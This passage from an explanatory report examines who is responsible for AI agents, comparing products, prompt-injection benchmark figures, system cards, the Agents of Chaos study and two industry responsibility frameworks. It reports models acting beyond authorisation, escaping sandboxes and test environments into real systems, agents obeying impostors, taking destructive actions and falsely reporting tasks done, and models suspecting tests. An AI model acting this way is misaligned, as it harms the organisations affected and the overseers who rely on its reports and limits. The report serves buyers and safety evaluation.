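Staufer and colleagues examine three products more closely, one from each category. They differ in how many companies control the agent.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze Agents |
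|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the model? | OpenAI | Unclear from public information | OpenAI |
| Who designs the agent? | OpenAI | Perplexity | HubSpot, with settings from the buyer |
| Where does it act? | On a virtual computer run by OpenAI | In the user's browser | Mostly on the buyer's records and business tools |
| Does it ask for approval? | Yes, for steps such as purchases | The researchers never saw it ask | By default, but automatic triggers can bypass this |
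| Can the user stop it? | At any time | At any time | No documented way |
| Compliance standards | Unclear, probably as for ChatGPT | SOC 2, GDPR, PCI | SOC 2, GDPR, HIPAA and others |
| Published safety results for the agent | System card | None found | None |

ChatGPT Agent comes closest to having one company in charge. OpenAI trains the model, builds the software around it and runs the computer it works on, so it can test all of these together. OpenAI also publishes far more than most vendors, but it notes that the prompt-injection scores in its system card measure only the model's behaviour, without the product's other safeguards. A buyer therefore can't tell from these scores how often an attack gets past all the product's safeguards.

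The card also goes out of date quickly. In July 2025, OpenAI listed disabling the agent's memory as one of its protections against prompt injection, but warned that it might revisit that decision. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, from the end of that year, records that the agent can access past chats and stored memories. If the entry is correct, OpenAI had dropped one of its published protections within six months.

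The same entry lists outside testing by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although the paper leaves ChatGPT Agent off its list of three products with documented third-party testing. SecureBio looked at biological risks, so a shop would learn very little from its results about how the agent handles refunds. Outside testing often focuses on the model and on severe misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones.

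Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent. Perplexity advertises it for tasks ranging from sorting email to buying groceries, so it may act in accounts where the user is already logged in. The AI Agent Index lists "None found" for Comet's sandboxing, internal safety results, outside testing and benchmarks. Perplexity has published research on resisting prompt injection, but the Index found no results for Comet itself.

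Outsiders supplied some of the missing evidence. In 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection from web pages. Other researchers found that a crafted link could extract data from services the user had connected. A buyer could not have learned of either problem from Comet's listed compliance standards, because PCI concerns the handling of payment-card data and GDPR is a European privacy law rather than a test that a product passes.

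Staufer and colleagues write that Comet's users cannot easily intervene before it finishes a task, but their entry for Comet says that users can pause or stop it at any time. Both may be true if stopping the agent is the only way to correct it. Users could then prevent further damage only after noticing a mistake.

With Breeze, a buyer builds an agent by filling in HubSpot's templates. HubSpot's software automatically chooses which OpenAI model the agent uses, and the buyer decides what the agent may do and what triggers it. An agent might start whenever somebody changes a customer record and finish without anyone approving its work. Because it acts mainly on the buyer's own records, it has fewer ways to harm outsiders than a browser agent. But OpenAI doesn't know how the buyer has set up the agent, HubSpot may see only part of how it runs, and the buyer doesn't know how often the model makes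 mistakes.

HubSpot commissioned a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, but published neither the method nor the results. G2, a software marketplace, has since tested one of HubSpot's agents. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* reports that the agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 standard tasks and scored 69% for complying with policy. These scores mostly describe how well the agent serves customers rather than how much harm it could do, and G2's setup may differ a lot from a buyer's. Still, they show that someone without access to HubSpot's internal systems can run an agent-level evaluation and publish the result.

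### Is nobody clearly responsible?

Staufer and colleagues conclude that in this layered supply chain "no single entity bears clear responsibility". Their evidence better fits the milder claim on the Index's home page that spreading responsibility across several companies makes it less clear who is accountable.

Many of the products have fewer layers than the conclusion implies. Outside China, almost all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, but ten of the 30 products come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google themselves. Another five come from Chinese companies, which generally run their own models. So for about half the list, the company selling the agent also trains models. Only five products in the whole Index disclose internal safety results, so at least five of the ten from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose none. This suggests that divided control is not the main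 reason for missing evidence.

Comet is also weak support for the conclusion, because divided control doesn't explain why Perplexity hasn't tested it against attacks and published the results. Perplexity controls the browser in which its agent works. Even if it relies on another company's model, it could run Comet against a few thousand malicious web pages and report how often the attacks succeed.

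Breeze supports the conclusion better, although it is fairly clear who could test each part. OpenAI can measure how often its model follows injected instructions. HubSpot chose the model and wrote the templates, so it can test the two together in their default setup. Only the buyer can test the triggers and permissions it has added. Problems can arise when one part changes after the others have passed their tests. A new version of the model could cause more mistakes in every Breeze agent at once, and in many other vendors' products. Staufer warns in the Cambridge release that a safety regression in one model could spread across hundreds of agents. Nine of the products let buyers choose between models from different developers, so a buyer may run a combination that the vendor has never tested.

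The Index has less information about who has a duty to prevent harm or who pays when harm occurs. Its entries link to each product's terms of service, but its findings cover what companies publish and control, not whom those terms hold liable. A contract could make one company clearly responsible for an agent even if five companies helped supply it.

Vendors also divide the work differently from one product to the next. Consumer agents tend to come with built-in limits, while platforms for building agents tend to offer optional guardrails. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to ask before completing a purchase, but buyers of AgentKit, its toolkit for building agents, choose which guardrails to add. A shop that picked AgentKit because of ChatGPT Agent's system card could build an agent without the protections described in that card.

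## System cards: what a model's test results tell the buyer of an agent

Most agents have no system card of their own, so a buyer who wants test results usually reads the card for the model the agent runs on. These cards are long. The one for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages and covers topics from biological weapons to the model's own welfare. The roughly nine pages on prompt injection are a good place to start, because they include a test that an outside firm ran on models from several companies.

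### One test, several companies' models

The firm Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, then builds a benchmark from attacks that work on many different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports the model's results on this benchmark. In each of 37 scenarios, an agent does a realistic job by writing code, using tools or operating a computer through its screen. Attackers plant text in the material it works with to make it do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks, and each score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts.

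| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

After 15 attempts, the strongest model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. These figures are now too old to use for choosing a model, because newer models have come out, including Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The problems in reading the figures also apply to newer cards.

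Anthropic published this comparison and its own models did best, so the set-up is worth checking. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without any protection specific to prompt injection. As far as Anthropic knows, the other companies' models were tested as offered to the public, which may have included extra protection. This difference, if it had any effect, would have favoured the other companies' models.

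The card also leaves out models that people had attacked in the competitions, which makes all the scores look better. Attackers tailor their attempts to those models, which then do worse. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer, but it means that nobody wrote these attacks for Fable 5.1. A fraudster who practises on the model that the shop's agent uses will probably succeed more often than the table suggests.

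Fable 5.1's score also includes answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when one of Anthropic's filters blocks a request as a possible cybersecurity or biology risk. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs and in about half of its coding runs. Anthropic reports that the switch made no difference, since attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs with Opus 4.8 and four times in 5,471 runs with Fable 5.1. But five successes are too few to compare the two models. Even if Opus 4.8 were twice as easy to hijack, a test of this size would show one success or none about three times in ten.

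### What "1%" counts

From this one test, a vendor could truthfully quote a success rate of 0.1% or of 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The lower figure is for a single attempt and the higher one for 15. If attempts are independent, a simple formula connects the two:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

Two vendors can both advertise a 1% attack success rate, even if one means the chance of success per attempt and the other means the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. An attacker who sends 100 emails would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one past the first vendor's agent, but only about a 6.5% chance with the second's.

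Real attempts are not independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. (The match with the 63% above is a coincidence.) The formula would predict 38% and 99%.

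The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If a third of them resist every attack on the list, repetition can't raise the average success rate above two thirds. The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger from a fixed list of attacks. But a real attacker can learn from each failure and write a better attack, which increases the danger. Both effects are hard to estimate for a particular shop.

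The shop also has to decide whether to look at the average number of successful attacks or the chance of at least one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 malicious emails produce one bad refund on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. If a bad refund costs $40, the shop can tolerate that risk. But if the same agent could leak the customer database, a single success might be a disaster, so the chance of at least one is the right figure to use.

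### What the product adds

The Gray Swan scores mostly measure the model without the safeguards that a finished product adds. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, with and without those safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone, and that none succeeded across 129 scenarios when a feature called auto mode was switched on. Auto mode scans incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and separately blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out, so an attacker has to get past both checks.

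The result is impressive, but it doesn't justify the word "solved", because an agent that failed in 2.3% of such scenarios would still get through 129 of them without a failure about one time in 20.

The safeguards also belong to Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Cowork and Claude Code. The vendor in the refund example rents only the model and writes the rest itself, so the zero applies to a product the shop has not bought. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Anthropic advises developers who build on its models to add their own safeguards. A buyer can reasonably ask its vendor which safeguards it added and how often attacks still succeed with them in place.

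### From the benchmark to the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent runs on Fable 5.1. It reads emails and sends commands to Stripe, so the closest part of the benchmark is tool use, where the attack success rate was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. The rate was 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen. If the vendor rebuilt the agent to click through Stripe's website, the shop would move from the safest category to the riskiest without a change of model.

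A model's failure rate also depends on how an attack reaches it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when attackers typed their instructions directly into the chat, but a higher one when the attack came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The refund agent works from customers' emails, so a vendor who quotes only the lower figure leaves out the relevant one.

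Even the ranking of models can change with the setting. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that on an earlier edition of Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% against the smaller Sonnet 5. In the browser test without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did better, with attackers succeeding 0.93% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5.

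A model's instructions also affect its test results. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it adds on claude.ai, its own chat site, improved how Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests. The refund vendor writes different instructions, and a line such as "settle every complaint in one reply" might make the agent easier to fool in a way that the card's scores would not reflect.

Permissions, by contrast, affect how much damage a hijack can do, not how likely it is. Gray Swan counts a hijacked agent as a success for the attacker, regardless of what the agent could access in a particular buyer's business. The shop might lose $40 or a whole day's takings, depending on its key and approval rules.

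A change of model is the most obvious thing that invalidates the score, and the buyer may not notice it. To save money, a vendor might move routine emails to Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model, which Pogorelec describes as much improved but less resistant than the company's larger models. An upgrade can also improve some results and worsen others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

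The benchmark also changes. After Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, Opus 5's score after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in the earlier edition to 4.8% in the September one, although the model had not become worse. A buyer who compared one vendor's score from the earlier edition with another's from the September edition could easily choose the weaker product.

Some findings do carry over, at least in direction. The Fable 5.1 card reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A customer who writes "your manager already approved this" is making such a claim. The model also follows instructions to say things it knows are false more often than Opus 5 does, when it judges the harm to be low. Both findings should worry a shop at least as much as the prompt-injection score, but they appear in the chapter on alignment,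 which a buyer looking for security results might skip. The shop can't use them to predict how many bad refunds to expect, but they are good reasons to test emails like that customer's first.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described the general problem in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, where a criminal emails people a link to a harmful web page. The email itself can be identical to an honest one. The harm is in the linked page, which isn't available to the model, so to reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where information about the context is available.

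The argument fits the refund agent well, even though it is mostly about people who misuse models on purpose. Refunding $40 is right only if the mug broke, and no test of the model can show whether it did. Someone has to ask for a photograph or check the customer's history.

Neumann and Singh cite this argument and add a second reason, which they call the cascade. Effects can build up or cancel out as they pass from one part of a system to the next, as in their workplace chatbot. They borrow the comparison of a blended soup, from which nobody can remove one ingredient to find out why the soup tastes wrong. Agents make this harder because they may choose their tools while they work, which leaves no fixed chain to test beforehand.

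Testing only the finished agent doesn't fully solve the problem either. Such a test can catch a bad refund, but it may not reveal whether the model, the vendor's instructions or a filter caused it, and so who should fix it. Neumann and Singh want audits to trace the steps that lead to an outcome, in addition to evaluating the model. Their paper proposes research directions rather than a method that a shop could use soon. Its main example is hypothetical, so it shows that cascades are possible but not how common they are.

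### What does belong to the model

The phishing argument depends on the model lacking information. It is much weaker when the information available to the model shows that an action is forbidden and the model takes it anyway.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found cases like this in GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity work, the model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then went ahead, for instance because it judged the action harmless. The rate was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off in all these tests.

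Anthropic's models showed the opposite trend on a different test. Anthropic put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because the test stayed the same, a difference that large has to come mostly from the model. The two sets of results show that a buyer can't assume a newer model will stay within limits better than the one it replaces.

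Dangerous abilities belong to the model in much the same way. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of 1,829 published software flaws, and it has that ability even when its job is to answer emails about mugs. But Anthropic's product range also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because whether the company considers the model safe to sell widely depends on the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model. Anthropic sells it to everybody as Fable, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and lets only organisations it has approved use it as Mythos, with looser ones.

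It is also more practical for a model's developer to run these tests than for each buyer to do so. No online shop could organise public hacking competitions to collect 1,804 attacks, or build 1,800 sandbox tasks. One developer can do this for thousands of buyers, who would otherwise repeat the work badly or skip it. Buyers of the same model also share its weaknesses. As the Fable 5.1 card points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and hijack every agent that obeys it, so a fix to the model protects all of them.

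Developers can also respond to a bad test result by cancelling a model's release, which no buyer can do. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled after its own tests found that the model had problems staying within authorised limits and telling users what it had done. A shop with a careful vendor might have caught some of these problems in a trial, but most shops would probably have learned of them from a customer.

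It is harder to judge how far to trust the tests, because newer models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Help Net Security reports that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's similar finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would at work, or worse if it decides that nothing it does in a simulation matters. AISI said that such awareness may have affected its results for GPT-6 Astra.

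A card can also describe a model slightly different from the one the buyer gets. thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an independent testing organisation, assessed an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the released one. Cards can change too, so a buyer who relies on one should keep a dated copy. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, adding, among other things, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

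On balance, a buyer has good reason to reject a model that scores badly, but good scores are weak grounds for switching an agent on. For prompt injection, changing only the model moved the 15-attempt rate from 1% to as much as 53%, a difference too large for a buyer to ignore. But no score covers the vendor's instructions or the shop's key, so it takes a test of the whole agent to find out how the model, instructions and key work together.

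### Agents of Chaos: testing whole agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run in February 2026. The team set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, messages and a lasting memory. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights. It could also use email and the chat service Discord, and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

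The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on their machines and got stuck in loops that wasted resources. They were vulnerable to people posing as their owners, and unsafe behavior spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

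One of these failures shows what a test of the model alone would miss. An agent was trying to protect a secret it had received by email, but its owner had given it no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its email program instead, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The same model might have caused no trouble if it had been able to delete the email. The refund agent could fail in a similar way if the shop removed its permission to issue refunds but left its instructions unchanged. It might keep promising customers money that it could no longer send.

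The paper also describes five attempts that the agents resisted. For instance, they refused to help fake the sender of an email, and one kept to its authorised route to some data instead of altering the files directly. So the behaviour that developers train into a model still provides some protection when the agent has almost no other limits.

A buyer can't use the study to estimate how often these failures happen, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and the eleven cases are a selection. One example is enough to show that a failure is possible. The study also doesn't support a ranking of Claude against Kimi, because it covered two models and six agents, each set up differently. The agents had far wider permissions than a sensible business would grant, and several of the failures would have been impossible, or much less harmful, with narrower ones. The findings are most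 useful as a list of things to try in a trial, such as having a stranger claim to be the owner or checking whether a task that the agent reports as finished really is.

Shapira and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for harm that the model's provider and the agent's owner both contributed to. They call on lawyers and policymakers to take up the question.

### When the tests did the damage

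The researchers had good reason to keep their agents on isolated machines. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several models under evaluation had left their test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and datasets. Eastern Eye reports that more than 1,000 agents took part. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences.

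Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In August AISI reported another case. During a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

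These tests were risky partly because they were meant to measure what a model will do by itself. To learn this, testers often switch off the safeguards that customers get, as AISI did for Mythos 5. They also choose tasks that tempt the model to misbehave. In the expected-harm formula, these choices raise both the number of harmful attempts and the share that the product's controls miss, so preventing harm depends almost entirely on the limits around the test. AISI's standard practice at the time was to give models internet access in these exercises, but it has since stopped.

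After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is plausible, and ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that such incidents have come largely from internal evaluations rather than customers' use. However, OpenAI is judging its own products. If OpenAI is right, the same models would not have harmed Hugging Face with different software around them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But those safeguards would have been needed only because the models went outside their task.

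Evaluation can also depend on outside suppliers. The three incidents that Anthropic found involved test environments supplied by another company, so a developer that hires outside testers has to check their controls much as a buyer checks a vendor's. The shop faces a similar risk on a smaller scale when it tests its refund agent. If it sends a few thousand invented complaints to an agent that holds a live Stripe key, any refunds the agent issues will be real.

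## Two industry frameworks for dividing responsibility

Shapira and colleagues left lawyers and policymakers to decide who should answer for an agent's mistakes. Within months, two industry groups addressed the question. The Coalition for Secure AI approved a framework in May 2026, and the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, released another in June. Both frameworks start from a rule that cloud companies have used for years. They agree on much of the practical work, but not on who answers for what the agent does.

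### The rule from cloud computing

When businesses began renting computers from Amazon, the company taught them that the vendor secured the cloud itself and the customer secured whatever it put inside, according to SiliconANGLE. Amazon is therefore responsible if a thief carries a disk out of the data centre, but the customer is responsible if it protects its database with the password "1234".

How responsibility is divided depends on what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the customer gets bare computers and looks after almost everything that runs on them. Platform as a service adds tools for building applications, and the provider maintains those tools. With software as a service, the provider runs a finished application, and the customer mainly looks after its own data, users and settings. In each case, under Cloud Security Alliance guidance, the customer can delegate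 managing a risk but remains accountable for it.

The rule works because the two sides control separate things, and a rented database doesn't make decisions. The refund agent does, and its decisions depend on Anthropic's training, the vendor's instructions and the customer's email together, so it is hard to say where the service ends and its use begins. SiliconANGLE similarly argues that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer, while agents spread authority over decisions along a chain of companies. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's announcement (2026), after a failure the model provider tends to blame the configuration, the cloud provider its customer, and the application team the model's limitations.

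### The Coalition's rule: one accountable party per component

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and names eight roles. A company can hold several roles, and some roles span two layers.

| Layer | What it covers | Roles | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Policies, legal compliance, training of staff | Users; governance (such as risk and compliance staff) | The shop |
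| AI Information | Data the agent may use | Data provider | Mainly the shop |
| AI Application | The agent's software, tool connections and safeguards | Application developer; agentic platform provider | The vendor |
| AI Platform | Computers and software that run the model | Platform provider; model serving; agentic platform provider | AWS |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider | Anthropic |

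The central principle is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party. The framework's tables list the other parties as responsible, supporting or not involved. In the usual sense of these terms, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result.

The model developer must design and train the model securely, test its security, safety and performance, publish documentation, and disclose new versions and known vulnerabilities. The Coalition also holds the developer accountable for the base model's susceptibility to prompt injection. This goes further than requiring a system card, because Anthropic is then partly responsible if instructions in an email hijack the refund agent.

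In the framework's example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get personal data out of a customer-service chatbot. The model developer is accountable for the model's weakness, the platform provider for containing the damage, the application developer for guardrails and data access, and the buyer for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. Each component has one accountable party, so four parties share accountability for the incident. This helps people decide who should fix what, but not how to split the costs. The framework leaves liability and remedies to contracts and law.

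The framework's rule that exactly one party is accountable also does not hold for the most independent agents. The Coalition grades autonomy from level 0, where the system only provides information, to level 5, where people review its decisions afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the buyer is accountable for what the agent does. At levels 2 and 3, where people approve its plans or actively supervise it, the application developer is accountable. From level 4, where people handle only exceptions, the agentic platform provider has "shared accountability" with the developer.

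Oddly, this sliding scale can make a company partly accountable for a change it had no part in. Suppose the vendor had built the refund agent on another company's agent platform. The shop could move its agent from level 2 to level 4 by deleting the rule that held refunds for approval, and the platform company would then share accountability for that change. The shop would still be accountable for the limits it set, which reduces the problem, but the framework doesn't explain how to weigh the shop's accountability against the platform company's.

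### The Alliance's rule: an owner who cannot delegate

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) builds on the Alliance's much more detailed AI Controls Matrix. The matrix lists 247 control objectives, which are things an organisation should do, such as having an independent audit at least once a year. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) explains that the objectives fall into 18 domains, each with an indication of who owns it. One domain, with 13 controls, covers the security of the model itself, including protection against prompt injection and model theft.

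The matrix distributes the objectives among five supply-chain roles. In the refund example, AWS is the cloud service provider, Anthropic the model provider, the vendor the application provider and the shop the AI customer. The fifth role is the orchestrated service provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) defines this as a supplier of platforms that integrate and govern models. It could be AWS, because it offers Bedrock, or the vendor, if it wrote its own software to coordinate the model and tools.

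The Cloud Security Alliance designed the matrix for AI services in general, and acknowledges that it doesn't fully cover agents that act alone, remember past work, use other organisations' tools or hand tasks to other agents. Agent 3SRM therefore maps the controls onto a ten-layer description of an agent. The Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) puts these layers into three groups: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3); agency, environment and execution (4 to 7); and governance and accountability (8 to 10).

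The most important addition is the Agent Owner, which is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. This is a stricter form of the old cloud rule. In the refund example, the owner is presumably the shop. Agent 3SRM also defines chains of accountability for sub-agents. If the refund agent uses a second agent to check delivery records and the second agent makes an error in reading them, the chain should still lead back to the owner.

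Having an owner helps anyone the agent harms, because there is always one organisation to complain to. But the shop, as owner, may know less about the agent than any of its suppliers do.

### Six duties for the refund agent

The table below applies both frameworks to the refund agent, assuming the shop buys it from the vendor as a finished product. The Alliance's column follows from its role definitions and audit guidelines, with the shop as Agent Owner.

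| Duty | Coalition for Secure AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Is there a clear lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Anthropic tests the model; the vendor answers for the agent's safeguards | Each provider has its own part assessed | For the model, yes; for the shop's exact setup, no |
| Tool permissions | The shop answers for access, the vendor for tool connections | The vendor controls its product; the shop owns the agent | No |
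| Refund limits | The shop sets the rule; the vendor builds the guardrail | The shop, as owner | Yes, the shop |
| Logging | Several parties, depending on the log | Every kind of AI provider keeps evidence on its own part | No |
| Model updates | Anthropic discloses versions; no table assigns retesting of the agent | Every kind of AI provider reassesses after significant changes | No |
| Emergency shutdown | The vendor builds the switch; the shop sets the policy | The shop, as owner | Yes, the shop |

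Refund limits and shutdown are the easy cases, because the shop decides how much it can afford to lose and when to stop. The Coalition also recommends testing the shutdown switch at least quarterly for agents under human supervision, and monthly or after each deployment for more independent ones.

Responsibility for permissions is harder to assign. The Coalition makes the buyer accountable for identity and access management, and the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections. The shop's Stripe key falls into both categories. Elsewhere the framework gives the agentic platform provider "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool use, but its table of application components puts the application developer in charge and gives the platform provider only a supporting role. A shop and vendor could each read the document carefully and conclude that the other should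 have limited the key's permissions.

The same ambiguity affects prompt injection. For a finished product, the Coalition makes the buyer answerable for raw user input and the application developer for documents the agent retrieves. A malicious email in the shop's inbox could count as either. The vendor is much better placed to handle such emails because it can scan each one before the model reads it, while the shop can't control what strangers write.

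Neither framework clearly assigns responsibility for retesting the agent when its model changes. The Coalition complains that healthcare organisations can't tell who validates model changes, but its own tables don't assign the job to anyone. The Alliance assigns almost the same audit duties to model, orchestration and application providers, and tells each to concentrate on the parts it is responsible for. All three could pass their audits without anyone having tested the parts together, which is the gap that Neumann and Singh describe. The vendor is the natural choice to lead the retesting, because it knows both which model the agent uses and what instructions it gets. The shop would still need to hear about the change, since only the shop knows its own approval threshold.

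The two frameworks disagree most about who is accountable for the agent's behaviour as a whole. If people supervise the agent and it still sends a bad refund, the Coalition holds the vendor accountable, while the Alliance holds the owner accountable. Both positions could coexist if the shop answered to the customer and the vendor answered to the shop, but only a contract or a court can make the vendor answer to the shop.

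Stripe is missing from the table because neither list of roles has an obvious place for the companies behind an agent's tools, even though they are some of the best placed to stop harm. Stripe doesn't supply the model, the agent or the cloud platform, but it enforces the strictest limits on refunds. Railway was in the same position when an agent deleted PocketOS's data, and the most useful fix was Railway's 48-hour delay.

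### Who wrote them and who uses them

The Coalition's framework has three lead authors, Bill Stout, Doyin Awofodu and Christopher Lawson. Other contributors and reviewers came from companies including Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell, which all sell AI or the technology around it. Parts of the framework go against suppliers' interests, such as making model developers accountable for prompt-injection weaknesses, even though a buyer might expect it to favour suppliers. But it didn't require anyone to retest the agent after an update, a gap that a group made up mainly of buyers would probably have noticed sooner.

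The Coalition's scope is also narrower than its examples suggest. The framework cites Air Canada's wrong advice about fares and a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, but its statement of scope excludes safety, misinformation and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The false toilet-paper price would be hard to fit within that scope, although the accountability tables could still help a company decide who should have checked the agent's answers.

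The Alliance's Security Controls Catalog Working Group developed the matrix with its wider research community. The Alliance also sells training and certificate exams, so it has an interest in people using its documents.

Both frameworks are voluntary, and the Coalition labels its own as outside the standards track. There is little evidence that companies have adopted either. The Coalition provides a plan for introducing its framework over about a year, but names no company that has followed it. It also says that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents", but gives no example. The Alliance makes adoption easier to see. Bregkou explains that companies can answer its 320-question assessment and submit the result to a registry called STAR, or go further and have an outside auditor check them. An entry would show that a company had assessed itself against the matrix, but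 would be weaker evidence that the company and its suppliers had agreed who does what.

### Should responsibility follow control?

Both frameworks rely heavily on the idea that whoever controls a part of the system should be responsible for it. This is a sensible starting point, because blaming Anthropic for a Stripe key it can't see does little good. The idea works less well when one company has the control and another has the knowledge.

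Anthropic controls the model but doesn't know how the shop uses it. Suppose a new version becomes slightly more likely to accept unverified claims of authorisation, as Fable 5.1 did. This hardly matters in a tool that drafts blog posts, but it costs money in a refund agent. Anthropic can't foresee every such loss, but it can know about the tendency and publish it, and the vendor can test how it affects refunds. Crane had a similar problem as a buyer. He controlled the key he created at Railway but didn't know it could delete his data.

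Responsibility is just as hard to assign when someone knows about a risk but can't control it. Lemkin knew that Replit's agent misreported its work, but he couldn't enforce a code freeze. He had some responsibility because he could have stopped using the product, but it would be unfair to hold him fully responsible just because he had seen the warning signs.

Suppliers also partly decide who has control. If responsibility follows control, a vendor can pass its responsibility to the customer by making a built-in safeguard optional, even though this removes a protection. This is one reason not to assign responsibility by control alone, and Reed and colleagues do not do so. They call it "doctrinally incoherent" to allocate the whole of a joint outcome to one member of the chain, which is a good reason to treat the Agent Owner as the first party to answer for an outcome, but not the only one.

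A fairer rule would make the party with control fix the problem and the party with knowledge warn the others. The Coalition comes close to this by requiring model developers to disclose vulnerabilities. Such a warning is useful only if the vendor reads it and tells the shop.

### How responsibility gets lost along the chain

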